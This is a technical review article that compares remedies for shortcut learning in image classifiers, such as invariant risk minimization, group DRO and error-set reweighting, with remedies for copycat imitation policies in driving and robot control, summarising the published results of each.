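# Remedies for shortcut learning in classifiers compared with remedies for copycat imitation policies

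## Shortcuts in classifiers and copying in imitation policies

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning system learns a rule that works on its training data but fails when conditions change. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which assign labels such as "cow" to pictures. A similar failure occurs in imitation learning, where a program learns to drive a car or move a robot from recordings of an expert. The learned program, called a policy, takes observations as input and outputs actions. It can reach a very low error on the recordings by repeating the previous action, but a car it controls may then stop at a red light and stay there after the light turns green.

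The resemblance suggests that a remedy for one failure should help with the other. That depends on how similar the two failures are, and researchers disagree about this.

### The cow and the grass

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the word "shortcut" its present technical sense in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. One of their main examples is a network that seems to classify cows well but fails when a cow appears somewhere other than grassland. Most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, so a rule that detects grass gets most of the labels right. Grass here is a spurious feature, an input that predicts the target in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

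*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the labels that a commercial tagging service gave to three photographs of cows. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but no animal. For the third photograph, also taken by the sea, the service returned "mammal" but not "cow".

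In the same paper, Beery and her co-authors measured how a change of location affects a classifier's accuracy. They used pictures from 20 wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, each fixed in place so that its background hardly varied, and trained a network on pictures from ten of them. The network mislabelled 19.06% of the animals in pictures that those ten cameras took on other days, and 41.04% at nine new locations. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. The rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones, so the background was evidently not the only thing that had changed.

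Ordinary training, which minimises average error on the training data, does not protect against this. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. The stars are always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network trained on these pictures learns to classify by position, so it does very well on new pictures made in the same way but falls to random guessing when the shapes appear in other corners. Rules based on shape and on position fit the training set equally well, so the data provides no basis for preferring the intended rule. Both rules also do equally well on a held-out test set from the same source. More data of the same kind rarely helps, because the link between cows and grass is as strong in a million holiday photographs as in a thousand.

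### The car at the red light

Behaviour cloning, the standard way to train an imitation policy, is much like training a classifier. It uses supervised learning, which means learning from inputs paired with correct answers, to predict the expert's action from recorded observations. For a driving policy, the input is a dashboard camera image instead of an animal photograph, and the label is what the human driver did at that moment.

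One picture is often too little to drive by, since it does not show how fast the car ahead is moving. Engineers therefore like to give the policy an observation history, meaning the recent past observations along with the current one. In the notation of Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, the policy π receives the last H observations,

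õ_t = (o_t, o_{t−1}, …, o_{t−H+1}),

and training looks for the parameters θ that maximise the sum of log π_θ(a_i | õ_i) over all recorded examples i. In words, it makes the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible given what the camera had just seen. The sum contains no term for whether the car gets anywhere.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the copycat problem with a car that waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. The driver has two actions, brake and throttle. The recorded action is brake in every frame until the light changes, and throttle in every frame after that. A policy that always repeats the previous action is therefore wrong at exactly one frame. The policy doesn't need the previous action as an input, because it can infer it from the images. If two successive frames show the same view, the car was standing still, so the previous action was brake.

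A policy that repeats the previous action can match the driver in more frames than a policy that drives better. In a recording of 1,000 frames where the driver's action changes ten times, with five stops and five starts, repeating the last action is right in 990 frames, or 99%. A policy that responds correctly to every light but picks the wrong pedal in twenty frames where the choice matters little scores 98%. Yet if the copying policy controls a car stopped at a red light, it keeps braking after the light turns green because it repeats its last action regardless of the light, and the car never moves. Recording the same drive at twice the frame rate would spread the ten changes over 2,000 frames and raise the copying policy's score to 99.5% without improving its driving.

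The score is so misleading because the recording shows the policy the expert's action one frame late. At the first green frame, a copycat policy, which mostly repeats the previous action, predicts braking and is wrong. By the next frame, the history shows the effect of the expert's throttle, so repeating the previous action is correct again. On the road, no expert makes the change, and the policy repeats its own previous action. Engineers call a test on recorded expert data open loop, and a test in which the policy acts and meets the consequences closed loop. A copycat policy can pass an open-loop test almost perfectly and still fail a closed-loop test completely.

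According to Wen and colleagues, copying arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from the observation history. Driving meets both conditions. Drivers hold a pedal for seconds at a time while a camera records a dozen or more frames a second, and the motion between frames reveals how the pedals were used.

### Reports and measurements of copying

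Engineers anticipated this problem long before it was named. In *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning* (usually cited as Muller and colleagues, 2006), LeCun, Muller and colleagues trained a half-metre-long truck to steer around obstacles from a human driver's example. They gave the network a single pair of stereo images and no memory, although several successive frames would have made nearby obstacles easier to pick out. They reasoned that because steering is smooth, the current rate of turn is an excellent predictor of the next steering angle. A network with several frames could therefore read off the rate of turn and repeat it, and the robot "would simply turn in circles". They offered this as a reason for their design and did not report an experiment.

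*Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest early numbers. Its policies were trained to imitate the built-in navigation system of the video game Grand Theft Auto V, using 2.5 million frames. They received the front camera image and an overhead map of nearby cars and pedestrians, which in some versions also showed the path the policy's own car had just taken. For open-loop performance, the paper reports the negative log-likelihood of the expert's held-out actions, which it calls perplexity (lower is better). For closed-loop performance, it reports the average distance driven between interventions, when the game's own driver had to take over because the car had got stuck or had stood still for 30 seconds.

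With the history, perplexity improved from 0.989 to 0.834, but distance fell from 268.95 to 144.92 and collisions per 100 metres rose from 3.38 to 6.49, though with a wide spread between runs. The same reversal appeared when the map always pointed north instead of in the direction of travel, with perplexity improving from 0.969 to 0.853 and distance falling from 235.85 to 96.70. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, reproduced the first comparison as strong evidence that such policies mistake the causes of the expert's actions. Wang and colleagues had attributed the result to behaviour cloning's tendency to overfit to the expert's data distribution. The figures are compatible with either explanation, because they show that more information gave better predictions and worse driving, but not what the policy was doing instead of driving well.

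Wen and colleagues tested whether cloned policies copy their past actions. If a policy does, its actions should be easier to predict from its own past actions than the expert's are from the expert's. They cloned experts in six simulated robot-control tasks, giving each policy the current observation and the one before it. Then they trained a small separate network to predict the next action from the previous nine, once on the expert's runs and once on the clone's. The clone was more predictable in all six tasks. In Ant, where a simulated four-legged body learns to walk, the mean squared error of the predictions was 0.0691 for the expert and 0.0066 for the clone, about a tenfold difference. In Hopper, which uses a one-legged body, the errors were 0.00860 and 0.00107, about an eightfold difference.

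The clone's actions might be more predictable than the expert's only because cloning smooths out randomness in the expert's behaviour. But the clone also tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward in the tasks where it was most predictable relative to the expert. This correlation rests on only six tasks, but the videos also suggest copying. One simulated walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some clones of a running robot never left their resting position.

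A policy can fail like this without a history. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, gave theirs a single image and the car's current speed, because without the speed it could not learn when to accelerate or brake. The speed reading was enough to cause the failure, because a car that is standing still in the training data nearly always stays still in the next frame. The policy came to associate low speed with no acceleration, so it stopped too often and had difficulty starting again. Codevilla and colleagues named this the inertia problem. In their driving simulator, they counted the episodes that failed after the car had stood for at least eight seconds without trying to use the throttle, and the share of such failures rose with the amount of training data. They compared 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of demonstrations,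 and in most conditions the policies trained on 10 hours drove best. Their explanation is that further hours of ordinary driving add far more examples of common behaviour than of rare reactions.

According to *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021), *copycat problem*, *inertia problem* and *causal confusion* all refer to the same failure. The paper also points out that a policy can improve when given a history and still perform worse than it would without the copying. A policy that drives better with a history than without one may therefore still be copying to some degree.

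The symptom persists after several generations of methods. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained policies for a simulated robot arm on an endless stream of fresh demonstrations from a scripted expert, which rules out both a shortage of data and the memorising of particular examples. Policies that also received the preceding 24 states fitted the demonstrations better but could still perform worse at the task. Park and Levine consider two explanations, which are that the policies copy, or that a longer input gives them more ways to meet something unfamiliar. They have no conclusive answer yet, so there is reason for caution about the older results too. Copying would make a policy drive worse when it is given a history, but worse driving doesn't prove copying unless someone also examines the actions, as Wen and colleagues did.

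### What a policy does to its own inputs

Both failures involve covariate shift, a difference between the inputs seen in training and those seen in use. The main difference between them is feedback, the effect of a policy's actions on its later inputs. For a classifier, the shift comes from outside, so a photograph of a cow on a beach would be the same whatever label the classifier had given the previous image.

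*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways a policy's previous action can affect its next decision. The action changes the world, so a car that has just braked takes its next image at a lower speed. The action may also be a direct input to the policy, if engineers have included it. Either way, one wrong decision to brake becomes part of the evidence for the next decision, and a policy that has latched onto its previous action, as Spencer and colleagues put it, keeps braking. Errors can then accumulate over a drive.

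Suppose that one cow in a hundred stands on sand. A classifier that relies on grass mislabels that cow, but the mistake doesn't affect how it labels the other ninety-nine, so its error rate stays near 1%. The copycat policy also errs on one frame in a hundred of the recording, but when it drives the car, its first such error can determine everything that follows. It can fail in ordinary weather on the same street where the expert made the recording, because staying stopped is enough to put the car in a situation the expert was never in. A low error rate on held-out examples is therefore a reasonable guarantee for a classifier whose future pictures resemble its past ones, but a poor guarantee for a policy, even on familiar roads.

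Good control often depends on past actions, as Spencer and colleagues note, if only to keep movements smooth. A driver halfway through a turn, for example, has good reason to go on turning. A policy without any information about its past actions might therefore lack something it needs, whereas a classifier can usually recognise a cow without the grass behind it.

Researchers explain copying in different ways and propose different remedies. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022) treats it as an ordinary shortcut, so the cow on the grass and the car at the light are examples of the same problem. Its remedy needs only the recordings and a hint about which part of the input matters most. De Haan and colleagues treat copying as a mistake about causes, in which the policy relies on something that merely accompanies the expert's action. They propose finding the real causes through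 interventions, which means setting a variable from outside to see what depends on it. Spencer and colleagues treat copying as a product of feedback, in which the previous action predicts the expert's action well on the recordings but predicts it poorly once the learner's own errors begin to shape that previous action. They propose correcting for this by running the learner in a simulator.

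## Copying as an ordinary shortcut: invariance methods

If copying is an ordinary shortcut, remedies for a classifier that relies on grass to identify cows should also work for a driving policy that copies its previous action at a red light. One family of remedies compares data from several sources. Suppose one set of animal photographs comes from Ireland, where most cows stand in fields, and another from India, where many walk along city streets. Grass predicts "cow" better in the Irish photographs than in the Indian ones, but the animal's shape predicts it equally well in both. If each photograph is marked with its source, a learning algorithm could keep the features whose relationship to the label is the same in both sets and drop the others.

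Engineers usually pool their data and shuffle it before training, which discards the record of which source each example came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed keeping the sources separate. The method treats each source as a training environment with its own correlations and searches for a single predictor that is the best possible in every environment.

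### How invariant risk minimization works

The method splits the model into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. If R^e stands for the average error in training environment e, the objective is

min over Φ and w of Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ), subject to w ∈ arg min_w̄ R^e(w̄ ∘ Φ) for every e.

The outer level of this problem minimizes error over all the environments together, as ordinary training does. The inner level requires that no other classifier on the same features does better than w in any single environment. If Φ passes on information about grass, the best classifier for the Irish pictures gives grass more weight than the best classifier for the Indian ones. No single w is then best for both, so the inner condition rules out this Φ.

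The exact problem is hard to solve, because every candidate Φ brings with it a separate optimisation for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty, in a version that they call IRMv1:

min over Φ of Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_{w | w=1.0} R^e(w · Φ)‖² ].

Here Φ outputs the prediction itself and w is the number 1. The gradient measures how fast scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would change the error in environment e. It is zero when no small rescaling would reduce the error. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the error.

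Their image experiment, Colored MNIST, uses handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but the experimenters flip it at random a quarter of the time, so even a classifier that recognises every digit gets only 75% of the labels right. They then colour each image red or green. The colour matches the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, in 90% in the other, and in only 10% at test. In training, colour predicts the label better than the digit does, so a classifier trained in the ordinary way relies on colour.

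A simplified calculation shows how the penalty distinguishes colour from digit class. Code the label, the colour and the digit class as +1 or −1, and measure error as half the squared difference. The best prediction from colour alone is 0.8 times the colour in the 90% environment and 0.6 times the colour in the 80% environment. A shared coefficient of 0.7 is too small for the first and too large for the second, which gives gradients of −0.07 and +0.07 and a total penalty of 0.0098. The best prediction from the digit is 0.5 times the digit class in both environments, so its penalty is zero. However, the colour rule has the lower error, 0.51 against 0.75 summed over the two environments. The penalty weight λ must therefore reach roughly 25 before the digit rule has a lower objective value than this colour rule.

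In the experiment, ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% at test. Invariant risk minimization reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network that saw the same images in greyscale, and so could not use colour, scored 73.0% at test. Invariant risk minimization therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy, although nobody had specified that colour was the problem. It did need careful tuning. *Fishr* (2021), which describes the same set-up, reports that the original penalty weight was about 91,257 and was found by a random search over 50 trials.

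### Too few environments and too weak a penalty

Two training environments were enough for the coloured digits, which have a single spurious feature. Arjovsky and colleagues also proved a guarantee for linear models, but they call it pessimistic, and the number of environments it requires grows with the size of the representation.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found exactly how many training environments the method needs in a simple model of classification. Each example has some invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, and d_e environmental features, whose relation to the label differs between environments. In the linear case, the best solution under the method's objective uses only the invariant features if there are more than d_e training environments. With d_e or fewer, some predictor that relies on environmental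 features satisfies the invariance condition and has lower error, so the objective favours it. In this model, photographs with fifty independent background cues would require fifty-one environments.

The threshold exists because spurious features can offset one another. With too few environments, some weighted mixture of features such as grass, sky and season has the same best classifier in every training environment. That mixture looks invariant in training but stops working in a new country.

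For nonlinear models such as neural networks, extra environments help only if they nearly cover the test conditions. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training data and all the features everywhere else. Its penalty is almost zero because hardly any training examples lie outside the region where it uses only the invariant features. Test data from a sufficiently different environment lie almost entirely outside that region, so at test the predictor behaves as if it came from ordinary training. If the environmental features are also strong enough and point to the opposite label, its error rate is at least 97.5%, less a small correction. The theorem shows that such a predictor can score about as well on the objective as a good one, but not that training will find it.

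The penalty is also weaker than the condition it replaces. The full condition compares w with every other possible classifier, whereas IRMv1 only checks whether rescaling the predictions would help. To see whether this matters, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. With the original percentages, the rescaling version finds the same digit-based predictor as the full one. They then let the digit match the label 90% of the time, and the colour match it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. When the colour matches only 10% of the time at test, the squared-error loss is 0.18 for the full version, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the rescaling version. All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers and differ only in confidence,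 so the failure is mild in practice. But it occurs in the kind of problem that motivated the method, and Kamath and colleagues prove that it can persist with infinitely many training environments.

Ordinary training has also proved a strong competitor. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four inventors of invariant risk minimization, later published DomainBed, a benchmark for methods meant to work in unseen environments. According to Kamath and colleagues' summary, ordinary training with current networks and data augmentation (altered copies of the training pictures) achieved state-of-the-art performance.

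Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite DomainBed and four other benchmark studies for mixed results, in which ordinary training sometimes matches or beats the specialised remedies. They list invariant risk minimization among the main families of remedy, with variants as recent as 2025, but it was not one of the five methods they retested. They also found that engineers can't reliably choose a method's settings when the validation data has few examples without the shortcut. This problem is likely to affect invariant risk minimization more than most methods, because its success depends on the size of one penalty weight.

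### Invariance in imitation

Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, adapted the idea to policies. They had in mind settings such as intensive care, where a learner can't experiment, so their method uses only recordings, which must come from at least two training environments. They assume that every observation combines two things. One is a state, which determines the expert's action and behaves the same way everywhere. The other is noise, which merely correlates with the action and behaves differently in each environment. They also assume that no hidden factor influences the expert. Training then combines five terms:

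1. An encoder extracts the state from each observation. A classifier learns to guess from this state which environment the observation came from, and the encoder learns to make the guess as uncertain as possible.
2. A separate encoder for each environment extracts the noise. From the state, the noise and the action, further networks must predict the next observation, which stops the encoders from simply discarding information.
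3. Another term reduces the mutual information between state and noise, meaning how much either one reveals about the other.
4. The policy learns to predict the expert's action from the state alone, as in behaviour cloning.
5. An energy model, trained beforehand, assigns low values to observations like the expert's and high values to unfamiliar ones. The policy incurs a penalty when its action would lead to a high-valued observation, according to the predictions from step 2.

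The last term is an attempt to address feedback using only recordings, by discouraging actions that would take the policy somewhere the expert never went. The first term enforces a different kind of invariance from the one Arjovsky and colleagues defined. Theirs requires the link between features and label to be the same in every environment, whereas keeping an environment classifier uncertain requires the features themselves to be equally common in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues warned that matching features in this way can enforce the wrong invariance, because the true causes may also be more common in some environments than in others.

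Bica and colleagues first tested the method on simulated control. In three simple tasks, they added copies of some state variables to the observations. They multiplied these copies by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other, and by a random number between −1 and 1 at test. In a fourth task, the arcade game BeamRider, they tilted the screen ten degrees to the left or right in training and left it upright at test. Their policies consistently scored higher than the competing methods. An ablation on the pole-balancing task CartPole suggests that the invariance term contributed the most.

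They also applied the penalty of Arjovsky and colleagues directly to behaviour cloning and three other methods that learn from recordings. They replaced the classification error R^e with each method's imitation error and added the IRMv1 gradient term. On the control tasks, this generally brought no improvement and made training less stable.

The second test used intensive-care records, with 2,000 patients in each of two training environments and one test environment. The policy had to decide whether to put each patient on a mechanical ventilator. Bica and colleagues added artificial variables that equalled the clinician's decision with probability 0.1 and 0.2 in the training environments and 0.8 at test. The penalty raised behaviour cloning's agreement with the clinicians on test decisions from 78.3% to 79.1%, but lowered agreement for the other three methods by 0.1, 0.5 and 2.8 percentage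 points. The full five-term method agreed with the clinicians on 85.5% of test decisions.

Bica and colleagues therefore show that invariance can help a policy ignore a spurious feature, but they do not show that the original penalty does. Their spurious features are more like grass than like the previous action, because the experimenters added them and gave them a different strength in each environment. The hospital test is also open loop. Patients often stay on a ventilator for many hours, so a policy that inferred the previous hour's setting and repeated it could score well in all three environments.

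*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) adds the IRMv1 penalty to the discriminator's loss in adversarial imitation. In this setup, the learner acts in a simulator while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's recorded steps from the learner's. The learner earns reward for steps that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Like other classifiers, the discriminator can pick up shortcuts. If it recognises the expert by an irrelevant detour, the learner earns reward for making that detour. The penalty is meant to prevent this.

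Their environments are demonstrations from different sources, or the learner's own steps from different rounds of training. They claim that the penalty works without labels for which environment each example came from. This appears to conflict with the original argument that pooling the data destroys the information the method needs.

The simpler of their two tests, a two-dimensional navigation task, gave mixed results. The learner imitated ten expert runs, in which the experts passed through different intermediate points on their way to the target. Ovinnikov and Buhmann tried four penalty weights and four numbers of discriminator updates on each of two standard algorithms. In their table, the penalised version beats its unpenalised counterpart in only 16 of the 32 combinations, although they report a consistent positive effect.

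The results were much better on simulated walking and running robots. The penalised version had the higher average reward in all 16 comparisons, although the spread between runs was often very wide. With one algorithm, the reward on the four-legged Ant rose from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304. The penalty also beat a different way of smoothing the discriminator in 15 of the 16 cases, so the gain probably doesn't come just from having some penalty. However, these results don't test copying, because the discriminator took single steps as input instead of histories, and Ovinnikov and Buhmann did not measure whether their policies repeated their own actions.

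### Does copying vary between recordings?

Invariance methods can be expected to do worse against copying than against these artificial features. Grass goes with cows because of where people happen to photograph them. An expert's successive actions are similar because cars and limbs have inertia and most situations last longer than one frame, which is true of every road and every driver. If copying is right in 99% of the frames of every recording, the link between the previous action and the next one is the same in all the training environments, and adding recordings from more towns would not change this. The IRMv1 penalty on the copying rule is then zero, just as the penalty on colour would have been if colour had matched the label equally often in both sets of digits.

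This is an inference from Arjovsky and colleagues' definition, not an experimental finding. It is consistent with Rosenfeld and colleagues' result that the method protects a nonlinear model only near its training environments. The recordings contain only the expert's past actions, so examples of the policy's own past actions have to come from running the policy.

The argument depends on how similar the recordings are, and some differences between them would weaken it. The most promising is a difference in control rate, the number of decisions per second. In the red-light example, the driver's action changes ten times in 1,000 frames. If the engineer keeps only every tenth frame and the changes are far enough apart, all ten now fall within 100 frames, so copying is right 90% of the time instead of 99%. By the same simplified calculation as for the coloured digits, the penalty on a copying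 rule shared by the two versions would be about 0.013, slightly more than the 0.0098 for colour. The right response to a red light is the same in both versions, and the engineer can create the second environment without recording any more driving.

But the scene also moves about ten times as far between frames, so a policy that judges the speed of the car ahead from this motion would look unstable too, unless it also received the frame rate. Neither Bica and colleagues nor Ovinnikov and Buhmann varied the control rate, so whether the trick works is an open question.

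Traffic density is of limited use because copying is accurate in both light and heavy traffic. It is less accurate in a jam than on an empty road, since drivers change pedals more often. But if the action changes in 0.5% of frames on the empty road and 2% in the jam, copying is right 99.5% and 98% of the time. The penalty is then about 0.0004, less than a twentieth of the penalty for colour.

Dense traffic also puts more brake lights in view. Invariant risk minimization allows for this as long as drivers respond to brake lights in the same way in every environment. The method of Bica and colleagues assumes that environments do not differ in this way. If they did, brake lights would help its environment classifier distinguish the jam from the empty road, and the encoder would learn to drop them.

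Another weakness of recordings from different drivers is that the correct rule can vary along with the shortcut. A nervous driver changes pedals more often than a calm one, but may also brake at a different distance from the same obstacle. A method that keeps only what is constant across drivers then retains little.

### Removing what the policy knows about its past actions

An engineer who already suspects that a policy uses the previous action as a shortcut doesn't need data from several environments to identify it. Wen and colleagues start from this suspicion and train the policy not to rely on the previous action, using recordings from a single source.

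The policy consists of an encoder E, which turns the observation history into features e_t, and a decoder F, which turns the features into an action. The obvious approach is to add an adversary, a third network D that learns to predict the previous action a_{t−1} from the features, and to train the encoder so that D fails. The encoder then maximises H(a_{t−1} | e_t), the uncertainty about the previous action given the features.

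This plan removes too much information. The previous action and the next one are so alike that features containing no information about the previous action can contain very little about the next one. For example, a driver who is braking for a red light was almost certainly braking a moment ago, so the encoder would have to remove information about the red light to hide the earlier braking.

Wen and colleagues solve this by giving the adversary the correct next action a_t along with the features. The encoder now maximises H(a_{t−1} | e_t, a_t), so it only has to remove information about the previous action that a_t does not already provide. Through most of the wait at the red light, the next and previous actions are both to brake. D can infer the previous action from a_t alone, so removing the light from the features would not raise this entropy. At the first green frame, the next action is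 throttle but the previous one was brake. Features that carry a trace of the braking then help D, so training pushes the encoder to drop them.

The full objective also contains an information bottleneck, which adds noise to the features and charges the encoder for every bit it passes on:

min over E, F, max over D of 𝔼[L(F(e_t), a_t)] + λ · KL(p_E(e_t) ‖ N(0, I)) − α · L(D(μ_t, a_t), a_{t−1}).

L is a prediction error such as the squared error. The first term is the ordinary behaviour cloning loss. The second measures how far the distribution of the features is from pure noise, N(0, I). The third is the adversary's error in recovering the previous action from the next action and μ_t, the features before noise is added. Training adjusts D to reduce this error and E to increase it. The constants λ and α weight the bottleneck and adversary terms.

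Wen and colleagues tested the method on the same six robot-control tasks, simulated in MuJoCo, in which they had measured copying. They hid the velocities from the policy, so it had to compare two successive observations to know how the robot was moving. The table gives average reward per episode over five training runs, where higher is better.

| Task | Cloning from two observations | Bottleneck only | Bottleneck, erasing all past-action information | Bottleneck with target-conditioned adversary | Expert |
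|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 | 2,030 | 1,629 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 293 | 473 | 322 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 638 | 607 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −64 | −70 | −55 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 962 | 1,310 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,260 | 795 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

The full method earned more reward than plain cloning on every task, and more than three times as much on Hopper. Erasing everything did worse than using no adversary on four of the six tasks, which supports the reasoning behind the full method. Part of the gain comes from the bottleneck, which accounts for all of it on HalfCheetah and most of it on Ant. No method worked well on Humanoid, where the best policy earned less than a seventh of the expert's reward.

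Measurements on Hopper confirm that the adversary removed information about the previous action beyond what the next action already reveals. Wen and colleagues trained a fresh network to predict the previous action from the next action and the policy's features. With features from plain cloning, its mean squared error was 0.00038. With features from the target-conditioned adversary, without the bottleneck, the error was 0.00597, no better than the 0.00500 achieved from the next action alone. The treated policies also repeated themselves less, in that their actions were harder to predict from their past actions than those of the plain clones in all six tasks.

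The target-conditioned policy fit the recordings less well than plain cloning. On held-out data from Hopper, plain cloning predicted the expert's next action with an error of 0.00089, while the target-conditioned policy had an error of 0.00948, more than ten times as large. Yet the target-conditioned policy scored 683 and plain cloning scored 293. Some of the lost accuracy may still matter, because information that reveals the previous action can also be useful. For example, a policy should know that its car is standing still at a green light, even though this means the car was probably braking a moment ago.

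Training against an adversary is delicate, and Wen and colleagues needed to add noise and use different learning rates for the three networks. Seo and colleagues (2023) pursued the same goal without an adversary. Their Past Action Leakage Regularization adds a penalty that directly measures how strongly the features depend on the previous action once the next action is known. They recommend estimating this dependence with a kernel-based method, which uses similarities between pairs of examples.

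Wen and colleagues ran their tests on robots whose joint positions were given as short lists of numbers. They had not yet found a significant improvement with camera images, which a driving policy receives as input, and described the problem as open.

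## Copying as an ordinary shortcut: weighting rare examples

Most recordings contain a few frames where the expert's action changes, and these frames are evidence against copying. A collection of animal photographs likewise contains a few cows on sand. Ordinary training gives these examples so little influence that a model relying on a shortcut can get all of them wrong and still have a low average error. An engineer can make the rare examples count for more without changing the data or the model, but finding them is difficult.

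### Training for the worst group

Much of this research uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The classifier has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. Label and background together define four groups. In the 4,795 training images, about 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The exceptions are 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A rule based only on the background gets these 240 images wrong. Its overall error rate is 5%, but its accuracy on waterbirds on land is zero.

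Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimises the average error of whichever group currently has the highest:

min over θ of max over g of 𝔼_{(x,y)∼P̂_g}[ℓ(θ; (x, y))].

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, P̂_g for the training examples in group g, and ℓ for the loss on one example. The background rule does as badly as possible under this objective because it misclassifies every example in two of the four groups.

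Training on only the worst group at each step would make the process jump from group to group. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight q_g for each group, and the weights always sum to one. Each training step has three parts:

1. Take an example from one of the groups and compute its loss.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η_q · ℓ), where η_q is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to one again.
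3. Change the parameters to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to q_g.

With a step size of 0.1, each visit multiplies the weight of a group with a loss of 2 by 1.22 and the weight of a group with a loss of 0.1 by 1.01. If the losses stayed the same for twenty visits to each group, the harder group's weight would increase about 45-fold relative to the easier group's.

Weighting rare examples often achieves little on its own, because a large network can memorise them. The smallest group in the Waterbirds training data has only 56 pictures. With the usual settings, both ordinary training and group DRO reached 100% worst-group accuracy on that training data. On new pictures, worst-group accuracy was 60.0% for ordinary training and 76.9% for group DRO. On CelebA, where the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender, it was 41.1% for both. Once the loss is close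 to zero on every training example, multiplying it by a weight barely changes training.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore made memorising harder. They raised the penalty on large parameters from its standard value of 0.0001 to 1.0, so that the network could no longer fit every training example. Ordinary training then failed to fit the rare ones, and its worst-group accuracy on new pictures fell to 21.3%. Group DRO reached 84.6%, with slightly higher average accuracy (96.6% against 95.7%). Memorising still reduced accuracy more on small groups than on large ones, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant. This raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5% and lowered the average to 93.7%.

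A simpler alternative is to draw training examples equally often from every group. After a wider search over settings, this gave 88.0% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. It did not help on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another and the spurious feature is a word such as "never". Its worst-group accuracy there was 64.8%, below both ordinary training (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%). Fixed weights favour small groups whether or not they are difficult, and the network appears to have fitted the smallest group at the expense of others.

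### Letting a biased model find the rare examples

Group DRO requires someone to record the background of every training picture. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid most of this work by using a classifier's mistakes. They first train an ordinary classifier for a limited number of passes through the data, and collect the training examples that it gets wrong in an error set E. They then train a new classifier with the objective

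λ_up · Σ_{(x,y)∈E} ℓ(x, y; θ) + Σ_{(x,y)∉E} ℓ(x, y; θ),

which amounts to repeating every example in E λ_up times. The limit on the first stage is essential. A classifier that trains for too long memorises the exceptions and leaves the error set empty, whereas one that stops early has usually learned little more than the shortcut.

The method raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Across four datasets, it closed an average of 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO.

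Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how well such an error set should isolate the exceptions. Let ρ be the share of examples where the shortcut gives the right answer, and ε the share where the first model departs from the shortcut. The exceptions then make up

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

of the error set. For Waterbirds, ρ is 0.95. With ε at 0.02, exceptions make up 72% of the error set, although they are only 5% of the data. If the first model disagreed with the shortcut half the time, their share would fall back to 5%. The more faithfully the first model follows the shortcut, the better it serves as a detector.

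Exceptions made up a little under half of the real error set, judging by Liu and colleagues' figures for how much more often each group appears there than in the training data. Most of the rest were waterbirds on water. Only 23% of the training pictures show a waterbird, so the first model made many mistakes on waterbirds of any kind. These extra examples helped, since removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Swapping each example for another from the same group left accuracy almost unchanged at 86%, so the gain came from the mix of groups rather than from particular pictures.

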